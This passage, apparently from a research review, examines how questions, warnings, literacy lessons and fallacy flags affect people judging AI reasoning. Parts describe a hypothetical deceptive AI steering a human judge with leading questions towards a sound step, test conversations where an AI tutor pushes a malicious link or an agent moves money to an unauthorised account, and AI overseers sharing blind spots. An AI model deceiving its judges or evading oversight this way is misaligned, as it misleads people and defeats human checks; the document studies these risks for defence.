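For the video game argument, Business Digest reports that half of the participants thought the plain statement was logically correct, while 70% spotted the faulty generalisation when they saw the question. These figures come from a magazine's summary and cover only one statement, so they don't establish the size of the overall effect.

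Danry and colleagues claim an improvement for flawed statements, which is a rise in H as defined earlier. That rise could reflect better discernment or only more suspicion, depending on how often the questions also led people to reject valid arguments. A greater wish to consult other sources would fit either explanation.

The AI system in this experiment was always correct, which limits what the result can show about false AI reasoning. Participants who read a correct explanation and still misjudged the statement had rejected good advice. The questions did better than explanations, which means they reduced *underreliance* on a sound analysis. That is useful when a reliable system is checking an argument from a human or another AI system, but the experiment did not test what happens when the AI system addressing the judge is itself wrong.

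A mistaken AI might do less damage by asking a question than by giving an explanation. If it misreads a valid argument and asks whether the conclusion follows, a careful judge can answer yes and move on. But the judge may instead take the question as a sign that the argument is flawed and reject it, without ever seeing a stated reason to dispute. The experiment could not show which happens because the system never made a mistake.

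A sound argument also needs true premises, which a question about its logic may not test. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for software designers, reproduces another item from the experiment. The statement was that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, because Britain repealed its 2010 Equality Bill. The AI system asked whether the failure of one British bill means that other government actions must fail too. This question exposes the bad inference but not the false premise. The bill became the Equality Act 2010, most of which is still in force. The omission did no harm in the experiment, because participants only had to judge the logic. Outside the experiment, a reader might reject the argument and still believe that Britain repealed the bill.

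Asking whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't test whether the premises are true. This gap matters because deceptive explanations of false headlines were more persuasive when their logic was valid. A judge who correctly answers that the conclusion follows may feel reassured. Catching a false premise requires asking how anyone would know it is true, and the judge may need to look something up to answer. Microsoft warns designers that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises testing them with actual users.

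### Ten kinds of question for people who decide with AI

Most decisions involve more than one inference, so a questioner needs a way to choose what to ask about. Fischer and colleagues built their taxonomy for this purpose. They matched a classification of Socratic questions, which teachers use to make students examine their own reasoning, to a bank of more than 50 questions that users commonly have about AI systems. Designers normally use that bank to decide which explanation would answer a user's question, but Fischer and colleagues used it to turn explanations into questions for the user. For example, if an explanation method shows that a patient's age weighed heavily in a prediction, the system can ask whether age matters in this case.

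Their ten types are as follows, with examples for a doctor who is considering an AI recommendation:

| Subject of the question | Example |
|---|---|
| Information about the case | When was the earlier operation, and where on the spine? |
| Relevance of the data | Is this symptom important here? |
| The training data | Does it include enough patients like this one? |
| Whether the recommendation follows | Does this diagnosis follow from this symptom? |
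| Alternatives | Could another condition cause the same symptoms? |
| The doctor's own assumptions | Does the prediction change your first judgement? |
| Preferences of those affected | Would the patient rather avoid a long hospital stay? |
| Consequences | What harm could this treatment do? |
| Possible changes | Could the patient stop smoking before surgery? |
| How the model behaves | Would its advice change if the patient were five years older? |

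The AI-framed questions in the 2023 experiment correspond to only one row, the one on whether the recommendation follows. The row on alternatives addresses a criticism of cognitive forcing from the previous section, that people end up considering only the case for the machine's choice. Several other rows have little to do with catching a false argument. For example, a question about a patient's preferences can improve a decision even when everything the AI system has stated is true.

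The evidence for the taxonomy is expert opinion. Fischer and colleagues discussed it with an orthopaedic surgeon and an orthopaedic researcher, then with three education researchers, in informal, unrecorded conversations of about half an hour. They also presented it at a lab meeting of 12 people. The reviewers found the questions relevant and, in the medical case, saw no obvious gaps. None of them used the questions to make decisions, so the exercise could not show whether the questions improve judgement. One person at the lab meeting said the education questions were very close to ones teachers already ask themselves.

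In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a system that helps clinicians choose treatments for chronic low back pain as a working prototype, with five questions added next to its predictions. The six spine specialists they interviewed generally thought the questions would not help them much. Some questions covered things they always consider, such as previous surgery, and others covered factors they thought less important, such as the patient's age. They thought the questions would be more useful as reminders at the end of a long day, or to help inexperienced colleagues learn how the system arrives at its predictions.

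Six interviews can't establish whether the specialists were right about themselves. A doctor who thinks they always consider previous surgery may sometimes forget to, and people are poor at noticing their own lapses. But the interviews suggest that questions are most likely to help when they raise points the person judging the case would otherwise miss. That is hard to do with experts, because the questioner has to know something about the case that the expert hasn't thought of.

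Fischer and colleagues argue that decision accuracy is too narrow a test of such tools, and propose a questionnaire on whether the tool helped people compare options or notice their own assumptions. This seems reasonable for decisions without a single right answer, such as a choice between surgery and physiotherapy. It would be a risky way to test whether a tool helps people reject false AI reasoning, because people can feel more engaged without becoming more accurate. In an experiment by Cabitza and colleagues, mentioned in the taxonomy paper, showing physicians evidence for and against a diagnosis barely improved their accuracy but made them more confident in their decisions.

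Some designers go further and have the machine raise an objection. Drosos and colleagues (2025) studied provocations, which are machine-written criticisms of an AI suggestion that give no verdict on it. This is similar to using an AI devil's advocate, and Fischer and colleagues cite research in which devil's advocates improved the decisions of human groups. A provocation can raise a doubt that the judge would never have had, which a generic question may not do. But a machine can write a plausible criticism of almost anything. If every suggestion comes with one, judges will read objections to sound suggestions as well as faulty ones, and their discernment will improve only if the objections to the faulty ones are visibly better.

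### Sub-questions compared with the model's top two answers

An AI system can also use a question to ask the judge to handle the part of a problem that the system finds hardest. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this approach, which they call subtask delegation, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They were looking for complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either alone. Their 1,886 test items covered reading comprehension, fact-finding, difficult science questions, puzzles, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The AI system was GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI.

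Xu and colleagues tried two forms of assistance on the items where the model was least confident. In the "top-2" condition, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. In the delegation condition, the model split each item into about nine sub-questions and answered them all, then asked participants for help with those where its confidence was below 0.8. Afterwards the model combined the human and machine sub-answers into a final answer. The accuracy figures cover 122 items:

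| | Model right (46 items) | Model wrong (76 items) |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Top-2 answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtask delegation | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the model's top two answers raised participants' accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points, which was not significant, when it was wrong. Participants adopted the AI suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong, so they had limited ability to tell which suggestions to trust. When the model was wrong, participants who adopted a suggestion were still correct 22% of the time, because the second suggestion was sometimes right. Those who rejected the suggestion were correct 29% of the time.

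Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance and contrast it with delegation, which did not show the same asymmetry. They suggest that people who answer sub-questions without viewing the model's answers are less likely to follow its errors. The data support this only weakly. Delegation showed no asymmetry because it brought no significant gain whether the model was right or wrong, and its largest change was a 7.7-point fall where the model was right. The interface also displayed the model's proposed answer to every sub-question, with a badge for its confidence, so participants saw much of its reasoning. Even the top-2 asymmetry is uncertain. The two gains differ by about 12 points, with a standard error of about 7 by a rough calculation from the paper's confidence intervals, so the difference is not significant at the usual threshold.

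The delegation figures also measure people and the model together. Participants had to answer only a fifth of the sub-questions, and the model always wrote the final answer. On the reading comprehension items, delegation raised accuracy from 37.5% to 62.5%. This is not strong support for breaking a problem into questions, because the model passed only 0.5% of those sub-questions to participants and scored exactly 62.5% on its own.

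Fact-finding gives better evidence because people answered nearly half of the sub-questions. Taking the majority answer for each item, unassisted participants got 9 of 20 items right, the model alone got 6, and delegation got 11. These items often combined several facts, such as two events in the same year, and each fact made a natural question that someone could look up. On graduate-level science, delegation got 1 of 12 right, compared with 6 for unassisted participants. In some of those cases, the model confidently answered every sub-question itself and still reached the wrong conclusion. The counts are small, but it is plausible that questions help when a problem can be split into parts that people can check separately.

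Results were worst on the 17 deception items, out of 122 in total, in which participants had to decide whether the assistant in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. Unassisted majorities were right on 9 of the 17, and majorities given the top two answers were right on 13. Delegation was right on none, although random guessing would have got about half of these yes-or-no questions right.

Xu and colleagues read the sub-questions to find out why. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to make the user click a malicious link. The model split this item into ten questions about gardening, such as how to remove weeds and keep cats away. In another, an agent moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. None of these questions was about whether the assistant was acting suspiciously. Across the deception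 items, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

### Whoever picks the question directs the judge

The gardening questions show the main objection to this approach, which is that a question draws the judge's attention to some things and so probably away from others. GPT-5-mini's questions protected the deceptive tutor, even though nobody had told the model to do that.

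A deceptive system could do this on purpose. In the Planned Parenthood example, an honest question would be whether launching a bus tour means that the organisation announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". A deceptive system could instead ask whether an organisation that plans stops in several cities would need to publicise them in advance. The judge would correctly answer yes and feel more confident in the false headline. A fact-checker would have no false statement to point to, because the system only asked a question.

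The formula from the previous section shows how much could depend on the choice. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a false argument has five steps, one of them bad, and the judge has time to check only one. A judge who checks the bad step notices the flaw 60% of the time. As in the earlier example, judges who don't check reject 30% of falsehoods on general suspicion, while those who check and find nothing reject 10%.

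| What the judge does | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance of rejecting the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't check | 0% | 30% |
| Checks a step at random | 12% | 21% |
| Follows a question that targets the bad step nine times in ten | 54% | 59% |
| Follows a question that always targets a sound step | 0% | 10% |

Under these assumptions, an honest question nearly doubles the judge's resistance, and a deceptive one cuts it to a third. Both effects occur because the question replaces the judge's own search. The example leaves out correct arguments, where a hostile question could make the judge doubt a sound step.

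Questions can also favour one conclusion. Fischer and colleagues warned in the taxonomy paper that questions can be leading, and advised designers to write them with experts instead of using language models. In the 2026 paper, they nevertheless propose a way to generate questions with a language model. The LIME method estimates which facts about a patient raised or lowered the prediction, and the model turns that list into a question. One generated question was why the doctor would prioritise conservative care despite the patient's recovery expectations, previous surgery and neuromuscular conditions. The researchers had asked the model for this kind of challenge, and it may be a good one, but it lists several reasons against conservative care and none in favour, so the doctor sees only one side. A small number of the generated questions mentioned variables, such as haemoglobin levels, that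 were not in the patient data.

One reply to the objection is to have an independent system write the questions, so that the system making the argument can't choose where the judge looks. This would remove the incentive to pick a harmless question, but the independent system could still write a poor one. GPT-5-mini had no part in the deception it was examining and still wrote a question about weeds. Its instructions may have caused this, and Xu and colleagues propose a prompt that tells the model it is looking for deception. A stronger model might not need to be told. Xu and colleagues also note that an AI overseer may share blind spots with the system it oversees, and these would be hard to find from the outside.

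Another response is to set the questions in advance. A judge might ask of every argument what evidence supports its main premise, whether the conclusion follows, and what else could explain the facts. Because the questions are always the same, no system can use them to steer the judge towards a harmless point in a particular argument. But they can't direct the judge to the flaw either, which may be why template questions did worse than tailored ones in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues. The spine specialists likewise saw little value in questions that covered their usual reasoning. A persuader can also prepare for questions it knows in advance.

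Xu and colleagues suggest a design that would combine some of the advantages. The judge would go through the whole conversation in order and answer "Does this part seem suspicious?" for each section. Because the question is fixed and covers every section, nobody could substitute an irrelevant question or choose which sections the judge examines. They have not tested the design, which would be slow and assumes that each section contains enough information to judge it.

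No published experiment seems to have tested a deceptive AI system that asks questions of people judging an argument. *AI Enhanced Reasoning* (Danry, 2023) studied both deceptive AI explanations and AI-framed questions, but separately. Combining them would be a fairly small change to the 2023 design. Researchers could give some participants questions that target the flaw and others questions that target a sound step, for both valid and invalid arguments, and measure H and F in each case.

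The closest evidence comes from research on eyewitness memory. Researchers showed 200 people a video of a crime and then asked them questions about it, five of which were misleading. When a chatbot built on a language model conducted the interview, participants formed more than three times as many false memories as in the control condition. These participants had to answer from memory. A judge who receives a misleading question about a written argument can reread the argument, but only if something prompts the judge to look beyond the part the question is about.

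## Warnings and short lessons about misleading AI

A forewarning is a notice, given before people see an argument, that its source may mislead them or is trying to persuade them. It takes a sentence or two, and nobody has to analyse what the AI system writes. Because it doesn't direct the judge to any part of the argument, it can't steer them to a harmless part, as a hostile question can. But someone who knows only that a source is unreliable may believe less of everything it produces.

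### Why a forewarning should help

Psychologists have proposed two main ways that warnings might help people resist persuasion. People who expect a persuasive message may argue back by recalling reasons for their own view and objections to the other side. They may also give the source's claims less weight without examining them.

Petty and Cacioppo gave early evidence in *Forewarning, Cognitive Responding, and Resistance to Persuasion* (1977) that people argue against a message when warned about it. They warned people that a message would oppose their view on an issue that affected them, and had some of them list their thoughts before it arrived. Those thoughts defended the person's own position and attacked the opposing one. People who listed their thoughts ended up further from the message's position than people who had received neither a warning nor a message.

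To discount what a source says, people need some knowledge of its aims and methods. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, use the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and about how to cope with them. Shoppers use this knowledge to adjust their opinion of both the product and the seller. Most adults know that a salesperson may earn a commission, but fewer may know that somebody can give a chatbot hidden instructions to argue for one side. A warning can tell them this.

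Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, combined several decades of experiments on warning people about an upcoming persuasive message. In 17 studies that measured opinions after the message, a warning reduced persuasion by a modest 0.38 standard deviations on average. In seven studies that included people who got neither warning nor message, those who got both still ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the persuader's position than those who got neither.

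This average combines very different effects for different topics. Six experiments compared issues that mattered to participants, such as a university policy about to take effect, with issues that mattered less. Warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations on the important issues and by 0.01 on the others. They also had no significant effect when the researchers distracted people between the warning and the message. Both results are more consistent with people arguing back than with people discounting, which shouldn't take much time or interest. So a warning might do little for someone only idly curious about a headline.

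People who argue back against a message do not necessarily judge it well. In the studies that Wood and Quinn combined, the strength of the message's arguments made no significant difference to the effect of a warning. If warnings had improved discernment, they should have helped more against weak arguments than against strong ones. Seventeen studies are too few to test this properly, but the result fits Wood and Quinn's explanation that warned people think hard to defend the view they already hold. Every message in their analysis opposed that view. A warning of this kind therefore protects the judge's initial view, whether it is right or wrong.

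Warnings can also move people towards the position they expect to hear before they hear it. In 20 studies that measured opinions at that point, the shift was 0.37 standard deviations. It was larger when people expected an expert (0.71) and absent when they expected a peer. Wood and Quinn suspect that people give way early to avoid feeling gullible later. The effect disappeared when the researchers cancelled the message, so it probably matters little in practice, but it is a reason to measure opinions after the argument rather than right after the warning.

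### Warnings before political conversations

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested warnings given to 3,208 Americans before they talked with an AI system about politics. In one experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 topics, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The researchers told the models to argue against each participant's starting position, or in a random direction if the participant started near the middle. Conversations lasted at least three exchanges.

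The general warning was that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they sometimes make honest mistakes but somebody can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. In the second experiment, some people also read a specific warning that the AI had instructions to persuade them, and in which direction.

| Warning, compared with none | Effect on attitude (0 to 100 scale) | 95% interval |
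|---|---|---|
| General, housing | −1.81 | −2.89 to −0.74 |
| General, 15 topics | −3.23 | −6.51 to 0.04 |
| General and specific, 15 topics | −3.50 | −6.93 to −0.06 |
| All combined | −2.06 | −3.40 to −0.73 |

Knowing which way the AI would argue made no measurable difference, although it lets people prepare their objections. Wood and Quinn had also found that warnings of persuasive intent alone worked about as well as warnings that named the position.

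Orchinik and Rand report their main result as a 48.1% reduction in belief change (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%), which sounds much bigger than two points. A percentage reduction is the warning's effect divided by the shift that happens without a warning. If people move 4 points without a warning and 2 points with one, the warning has halved the shift but changed their position by only 2% of the scale. Unwarned participants moved 8.42 points on average, so even a warning that prevented the whole shift would have had an effect of only about eight points.

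Even so, 2.06 is 24% of 8.42, not 48%. The figures differ because Orchinik and Rand calculated a separate percentage for each of 32 comparisons, one for each warning with each topic or style of argument. They then averaged the percentages, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose, for example, that a warning removes 3 points of shift on each of two topics, and that unwarned people move 4 points on one topic and 16 on the other. The reductions are 75% and 19%, which average 47%, but 3 points is only 30% of the average shift of 10.

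They reasonably chose percentages because the shift without a warning varied so much between topics and studies. But this means dividing by a noisy estimate of that shift, since the second experiment spread its participants over 15 topics and three conditions, leaving about 27 people in each group. If an unwarned group happens to shift a lot, the warning looks more effective on that topic and its percentage also looks more precise, so the weighting may exaggerate the overall figure. The figure could also be too low. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even without a conversation in between, so some of the 8.42 points may not be persuasion. In that case, the warning removed a larger share of the persuasion that did occur. It is safer to summarize the warning's effect as about two points.

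The results don't show whether people became more discerning. The AI was instructed to change the participant's mind in every conversation, no condition had an honest adviser, and most political attitudes have no correct answer to score against. As a proxy for underreliance, Orchinik and Rand asked people how much they trusted generative AI in general. Trust fell by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale (interval −2.35 to 0.69). The drop was not significant, but the interval includes a loss larger than the two-point benefit. General trust in AI is also a poor guide to how people treat a particular adviser, because someone might still trust chatbots for recipes and code while discounting everything this one claims about housing.

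The missing condition matters because conversations with AI can also correct false beliefs. Orchinik and Rand cite work by Costello and colleagues (2024), in which such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The same warning might weaken that effect as much as it weakened political persuasion. If a warning lowered acceptance of true and false conclusions equally, r would equal l in the formula from the first section, and the warning would help only where more than half of the AI's conclusions were false. Orchinik and Rand call for tests of whether warnings make people more discerning or only more sceptical. Live monitors, which warn only when a particular message looks manipulative, are one attempt to avoid making people reject true conclusions.

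### Warnings that the AI makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, did include trials with correct advice. In three experiments, participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from images of tissue. Each image contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. A simulated AI system labelled 60 images "positive" or "negative" without giving reasons. It was wrong on ten, all of which had a narrow 60–40 majority of the same colour.

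In the first experiment, one group of students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems are not infallible, can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. Everyone in those two experiments also read that such systems can help to reduce human error, so even the group without the warning had read a favourable claim about AI.

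| Group | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on equally narrow majorities where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** (175 people) | | |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| No figure | 29% | 5% |
| **Experiment 2** (198 people) | | |
| General warning | 17% | 6% |
| No warning | 30% | 6% |
| **Experiment 3** (243 people) | | |
| General warning | 32% | 5% |
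| No warning | 35% | 3% |
| No AI | 4% | 13% |

For the groups with AI, the middle column shows overreliance and the right-hand column shows underreliance on the harder images. In the first two experiments, the warnings cut overreliance by 13 to 16 points and raised underreliance by at most two points. This resembles the invented defence B, which catches more falsehoods with almost no downside.

The third experiment repeated the second, with the same warning, and added a group that had no AI. The warning made no significant difference in this experiment while the AI was giving advice. Averaged across the two experiments, the overreliance rate was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. So the warning may help a little, but less than the second experiment alone suggests.

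The evidence that wording matters is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error protects people better than stressing accuracy. The "20% wrong" group did make fewer errors than the "80% correct" group, but the difference was not statistically significant. In earlier experiments by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, people accepted less AI advice after reading either figure, with no difference between the two wordings.

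Vicente and Matute were most interested in what happened after they switched the AI off. In the third experiment, people who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake on 15% of the relevant images if they had read the warning and 24% if they hadn't. People who had never had AI advice got 6% of these images wrong. Vicente and Matute count this as protection because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people without AI. But testing the warning's effect requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups directly, and they did not differ significantly.

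Most people in this experiment knew the AI was making mistakes. In the warned group, 85% reported noticing errors, as did 81% of the unwarned group. Those who noticed errors estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. People still followed the AI on a third of the images it got wrong, even though people could do the task almost perfectly alone. Most of them may therefore have learned little from a warning that AI can be wrong.

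The warnings did little harm in this task, but they may do more when judgements are harder. Anybody who doubted the AI's label could look at the cells and see which colour was more common. A person who doubts a fluent argument about physics often can't check it so easily, and can only accept it or reject it on suspicion. Vicente and Matute also cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people who read an explicit warning about bias became less likely to trust a model that was fair.

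### Labels that name the source

A shorter kind of warning is a label that identifies the author. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people read that an expert AI model wrote the message, some read that a human policy expert wrote it, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

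Persuasion knowledge may explain this, because an "AI-generated" label identifies the author but doesn't indicate that the message is one-sided or meant to change the reader's mind. The label in this experiment also described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some of the suspicion it aroused. Orchinik and Rand's warning, by contrast, described a motive and a tactic. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation. For example, one used short messages and the other used conversations.

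The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes work by Teigen and colleagues in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI, especially compared with a human expert. These ratings don't show whether people changed their minds, since a reader can think poorly of an AI-written message and still accept its conclusion. The survey also mentions a study in which disclosing AI authorship made little difference when the messages were tailored to the reader's personality, a technique that a determined persuader would use.

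When a label does reduce persuasion, it also makes accurate messages less persuasive. In another experiment in the survey, Karinshak and colleagues found that people liked vaccine messages by GPT-3 less when the label named an AI instead of a human authority such as the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If an effect like that changed behaviour, it would be underreliance that harms people's health.

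A "sponsored" label is closer to a true forewarning because it reveals that somebody is paying for the message. Research on influencer advertising generally assumes that such labels make people recognise the persuasive intent and resist it. Wood and Quinn's results suggest that this would work mainly for readers who care about the topic and have time to think about it. A persuader that wants to hide its purpose is also unlikely to label itself.

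### A text and a workshop

Short lessons are meant to give people more than a reason to be suspicious of AI. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One was a brief introduction to ChatGPT, and the other also covered how the model works, its limitations and risks, examples of its errors, and tips for using it. Pupils spent about four minutes on the longer text and about one minute on the shorter one.

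They then attempted eight puzzles from a mathematics competition, each shown with GPT-4o's answer and working. Half of the answers were wrong. These were the model's own mistakes, not deceptive explanations, and some were obvious. In a puzzle about weighing objects, 19 of the 36 pupils adopted GPT-4o's answer even though its working gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams.

Across both groups, pupils adopted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The averages for each group convert into the measures from the first section as follows:

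| | H (wrong answers rejected) | F (right answers rejected) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 44% | 19% | 0.73 |
| Text on limitations | 51% | 37% | 0.37 |

The seven-point gain in rejecting wrong answers was not significant, but the 18-point rise in rejecting right ones was. Taken at face value, these figures mean the lesson would improve pupils' decisions overall only if the AI system were wrong more than about 71% of the time. The study is too small to estimate this threshold precisely, and the true rise in rejecting right answers could be much smaller. Still, nothing in the results suggests that the text made pupils better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

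Rejecting a wrong suggestion also didn't usually lead pupils to the right answer. They did so 69 times and went on to solve the puzzle in 22 of those cases. Hesitating didn't clearly help them tell right suggestions from wrong ones either. Pupils who took longer over the wrong suggestions rejected more of them, and the same was true of the right suggestions. These correlations are consistent with long deliberation tending to end in doubt, whether or not the pupil had found an error.

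Puppart and Aru consider whether pupils failed to learn from the lesson. Pupils who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations, which they may have known already. If so, this would match the Deusto experiments, in which people followed the AI even though they knew it could be wrong. Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel (2023) that reduced both overreliance and underreliance, and one by Chiang and Yin (2021) that reduced overreliance by explaining that an AI system gets worse on unfamiliar kinds of data.

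In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tried a longer lesson, a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned how language models generate text and why they make mistakes. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, evaluated the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not taken the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot.

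Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts contained everything the chatbot needed, and half left out key information, which usually led to a poor answer. The workshop group accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. Their judgements of whether an answer was correct also matched the quality of the prompt more closely, which is a sign of discernment and not just suspicion. They accepted complete prompts nearly as often as the other group, at 74% against 79%.

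The workshop also seems to have reduced the harm from wrongly rejecting a good prompt. Untrained pupils who replaced a good prompt with their own scored about four points lower, out of 20, than when they kept it. Trained pupils showed no such drop, presumably because they knew what a prompt has to include. Overall, though, the workshop group scored only 11.4 out of 20, against 10.3 for untrained pupils. Pupils' ability to tell good prompts from vague ones, measured by a d′ calculated from their choices, was higher after the workshop (0.53 against 0.28), but the difference was not significant.

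Classes were assigned to the workshop by timetable, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The comparison of correctness judgements is also uneven because it covers only prompts that pupils accepted, and the trained group had rejected more of the bad ones.

The four sets of experiments are hard to compare directly:

| | What people learned | Time | Allocation | What the researchers measured |
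|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can have instructions to persuade | One or two paragraphs | Random, 3,208 adults | Shift towards the persuader's position |
| Vicente and Matute | AI makes errors | A sentence or two | Random, 616 people | Errors with right and wrong labels |
| Puppart and Aru | How ChatGPT works, where it fails, how to use it | About 4 minutes | Random, 36 pupils | Adoption of right and wrong answers |
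| Clerc and colleagues | How models fail, with practice in checking | 2 hours | By class, 116 pupils | Handling of good and vague prompts, judgements, scores |

Length may have little to do with why the two-hour workshop worked and the four-minute intervention didn't, because the workshop also had different content, included practice and was judged by an easier test. It seems more important that the workshop gave pupils a cue for telling good answers from bad ones, namely whether the prompt left something out. Chiang and Yin's text did something similar by describing where the AI system gets worse. A bare statement that AI makes mistakes contains no such cue, so it can only change how suspicious people are, unless they can check the answer for themselves.

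Checking a prompt for missing details does not reveal deception, because a deceptive system can give a false answer to a well-written question. Clerc and colleagues did not aim to teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, and the follow-up questions that helped with incomplete answers went to the same chatbot. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, some people asked the chatbot again just before they accepted the misinformation planted in its replies. Inoculation aims to give people better cues for detecting deception by having them practise refuting misleading arguments.

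## Fallacy and error flags on written reasoning

A flag applies to one passage, unlike a warning given before an argument, which applies to everything the source writes afterward. A good flagger leaves sound passages unmarked, so it could help a judge reject false conclusions without making the judge doubt correct ones. Whether it does depends on how often the flags are right and how the judge responds to them.

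### From argument to flag

A flagging system splits an argument into steps, usually sentences, and checks whether each one is sound. It marks each step it classifies as faulty with a label or a reason, and the judge decides whether to accept the conclusion.

The judge still has to decide because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Someone might argue that smoking is harmful because a neighbour who smoked died young. A flag for hasty generalisation would be right, but a judge who then concluded that smoking is harmless would be wrong. People may be more prone to the opposite mistake. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Morrison and colleagues in which most people who saw a flawed explanation for a correct AI verdict tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the verdict. This does no harm when the verdict is correct, but it could also keep people from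 rejecting a false one.

A flag can be a fallacy label, a highlight or a written critique. For the bus-tour answer about Planned Parenthood, a label might read "non sequitur", which is quick to read but useless to anyone who doesn't know the term. A highlight would mark the claim that the tour makes the headline true, without explaining the error. A critique written by a second model would explain that an organisation can run a bus tour without announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza". The critique gives the judge the most information, but it takes longer to read and is itself an AI argument that may be wrong.

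Highlights can also show how an error spreads. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes an interface that marks faulty steps in long chains of AI reasoning and the later steps "polluted" by them. A test user with no expertise in AI tried it on a 97-step solution to a calculation problem, and the interface traced a polluted step back through the steps it depended on. Some marked errors had little effect on later steps, apparently because the model had tried to correct them. An accurate flag can therefore mark an error that doesn't affect the answer.

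### What readers miss without flags

People can often spot bad logic unaided, but features unrelated to the logic affect how well they do it. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, gave 505 people in the United States a brief introduction to fallacies, then asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half the comments were fallacious. Different groups saw the same comments with different authorship labels.

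| Label on the comments | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments averaged about 3.8 whatever the label. People rated fallacious comments about 1.4 points lower than sound ones when there was no label, but only about 0.5 points lower when the label credited mainly a human. The smaller gap looks like a loss of discernment, although differences between average ratings measure discernment imperfectly. People who saw a human-led label also finished about three minutes sooner, so they may have read less carefully.

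The AI label did not make people noticeably more alert to fallacies than no label. Going by this experiment, AI-written reasoning would be more dangerous when readers see it under a person's name, for example when a colleague pastes it into an email.

Emotional language can also hide a fallacy. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had four language models rewrite 200 fallacious arguments to stir an emotion. The models added a personal story or a vivid image, or swapped in loaded words. Readers said which of five fallacies, if any, each argument contained. They called about 91% of the originals fallacious and about 86% of the rewrites. Their F1 score for naming the fallacy, which combines the share of each type they found with how often they were right when they named it, fell from 0.56 to an average of 0.48, a reported relative drop of 14.5%.

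Part of the drop may have occurred because the rewriting changed some of the flaws readers were meant to find. In an earlier check of eight models, rewriting preserved the original fallacy only 89% of the time, and the researchers then chose four of the better models. Readers may also have become more lenient, which the experiment could not test because the set contained no sound arguments, so it measured H but not F. The rewritten arguments were only slightly more convincing than the originals.

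### How many flags are right

Suppose 5 of the 100 steps in an argument are wrong. A flagger catches 80% of the errors but also marks 10% of the sound steps. On average, it raises 4 correct flags and 9.5 incorrect ones, so only about 30% of its flags are correct.

The figure is low because sound steps outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1. If e is the share of steps that are wrong, t the share of wrong steps that the system flags, and f the share of sound steps that it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

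e·t / (e·t + (1 − e)·f)

Catching every error would raise the share of correct flags to only about 34%. Flagging fewer sound steps helps much more, and half the flags would be correct if the share of sound steps flagged (f) fell from 10% to about 4%.

Flags that are right 30% of the time can still be useful if the judge treats them as places to look. A flagged step is about six times as likely to be wrong as a step picked at random, and the judge has 13 or 14 steps to check instead of 100.

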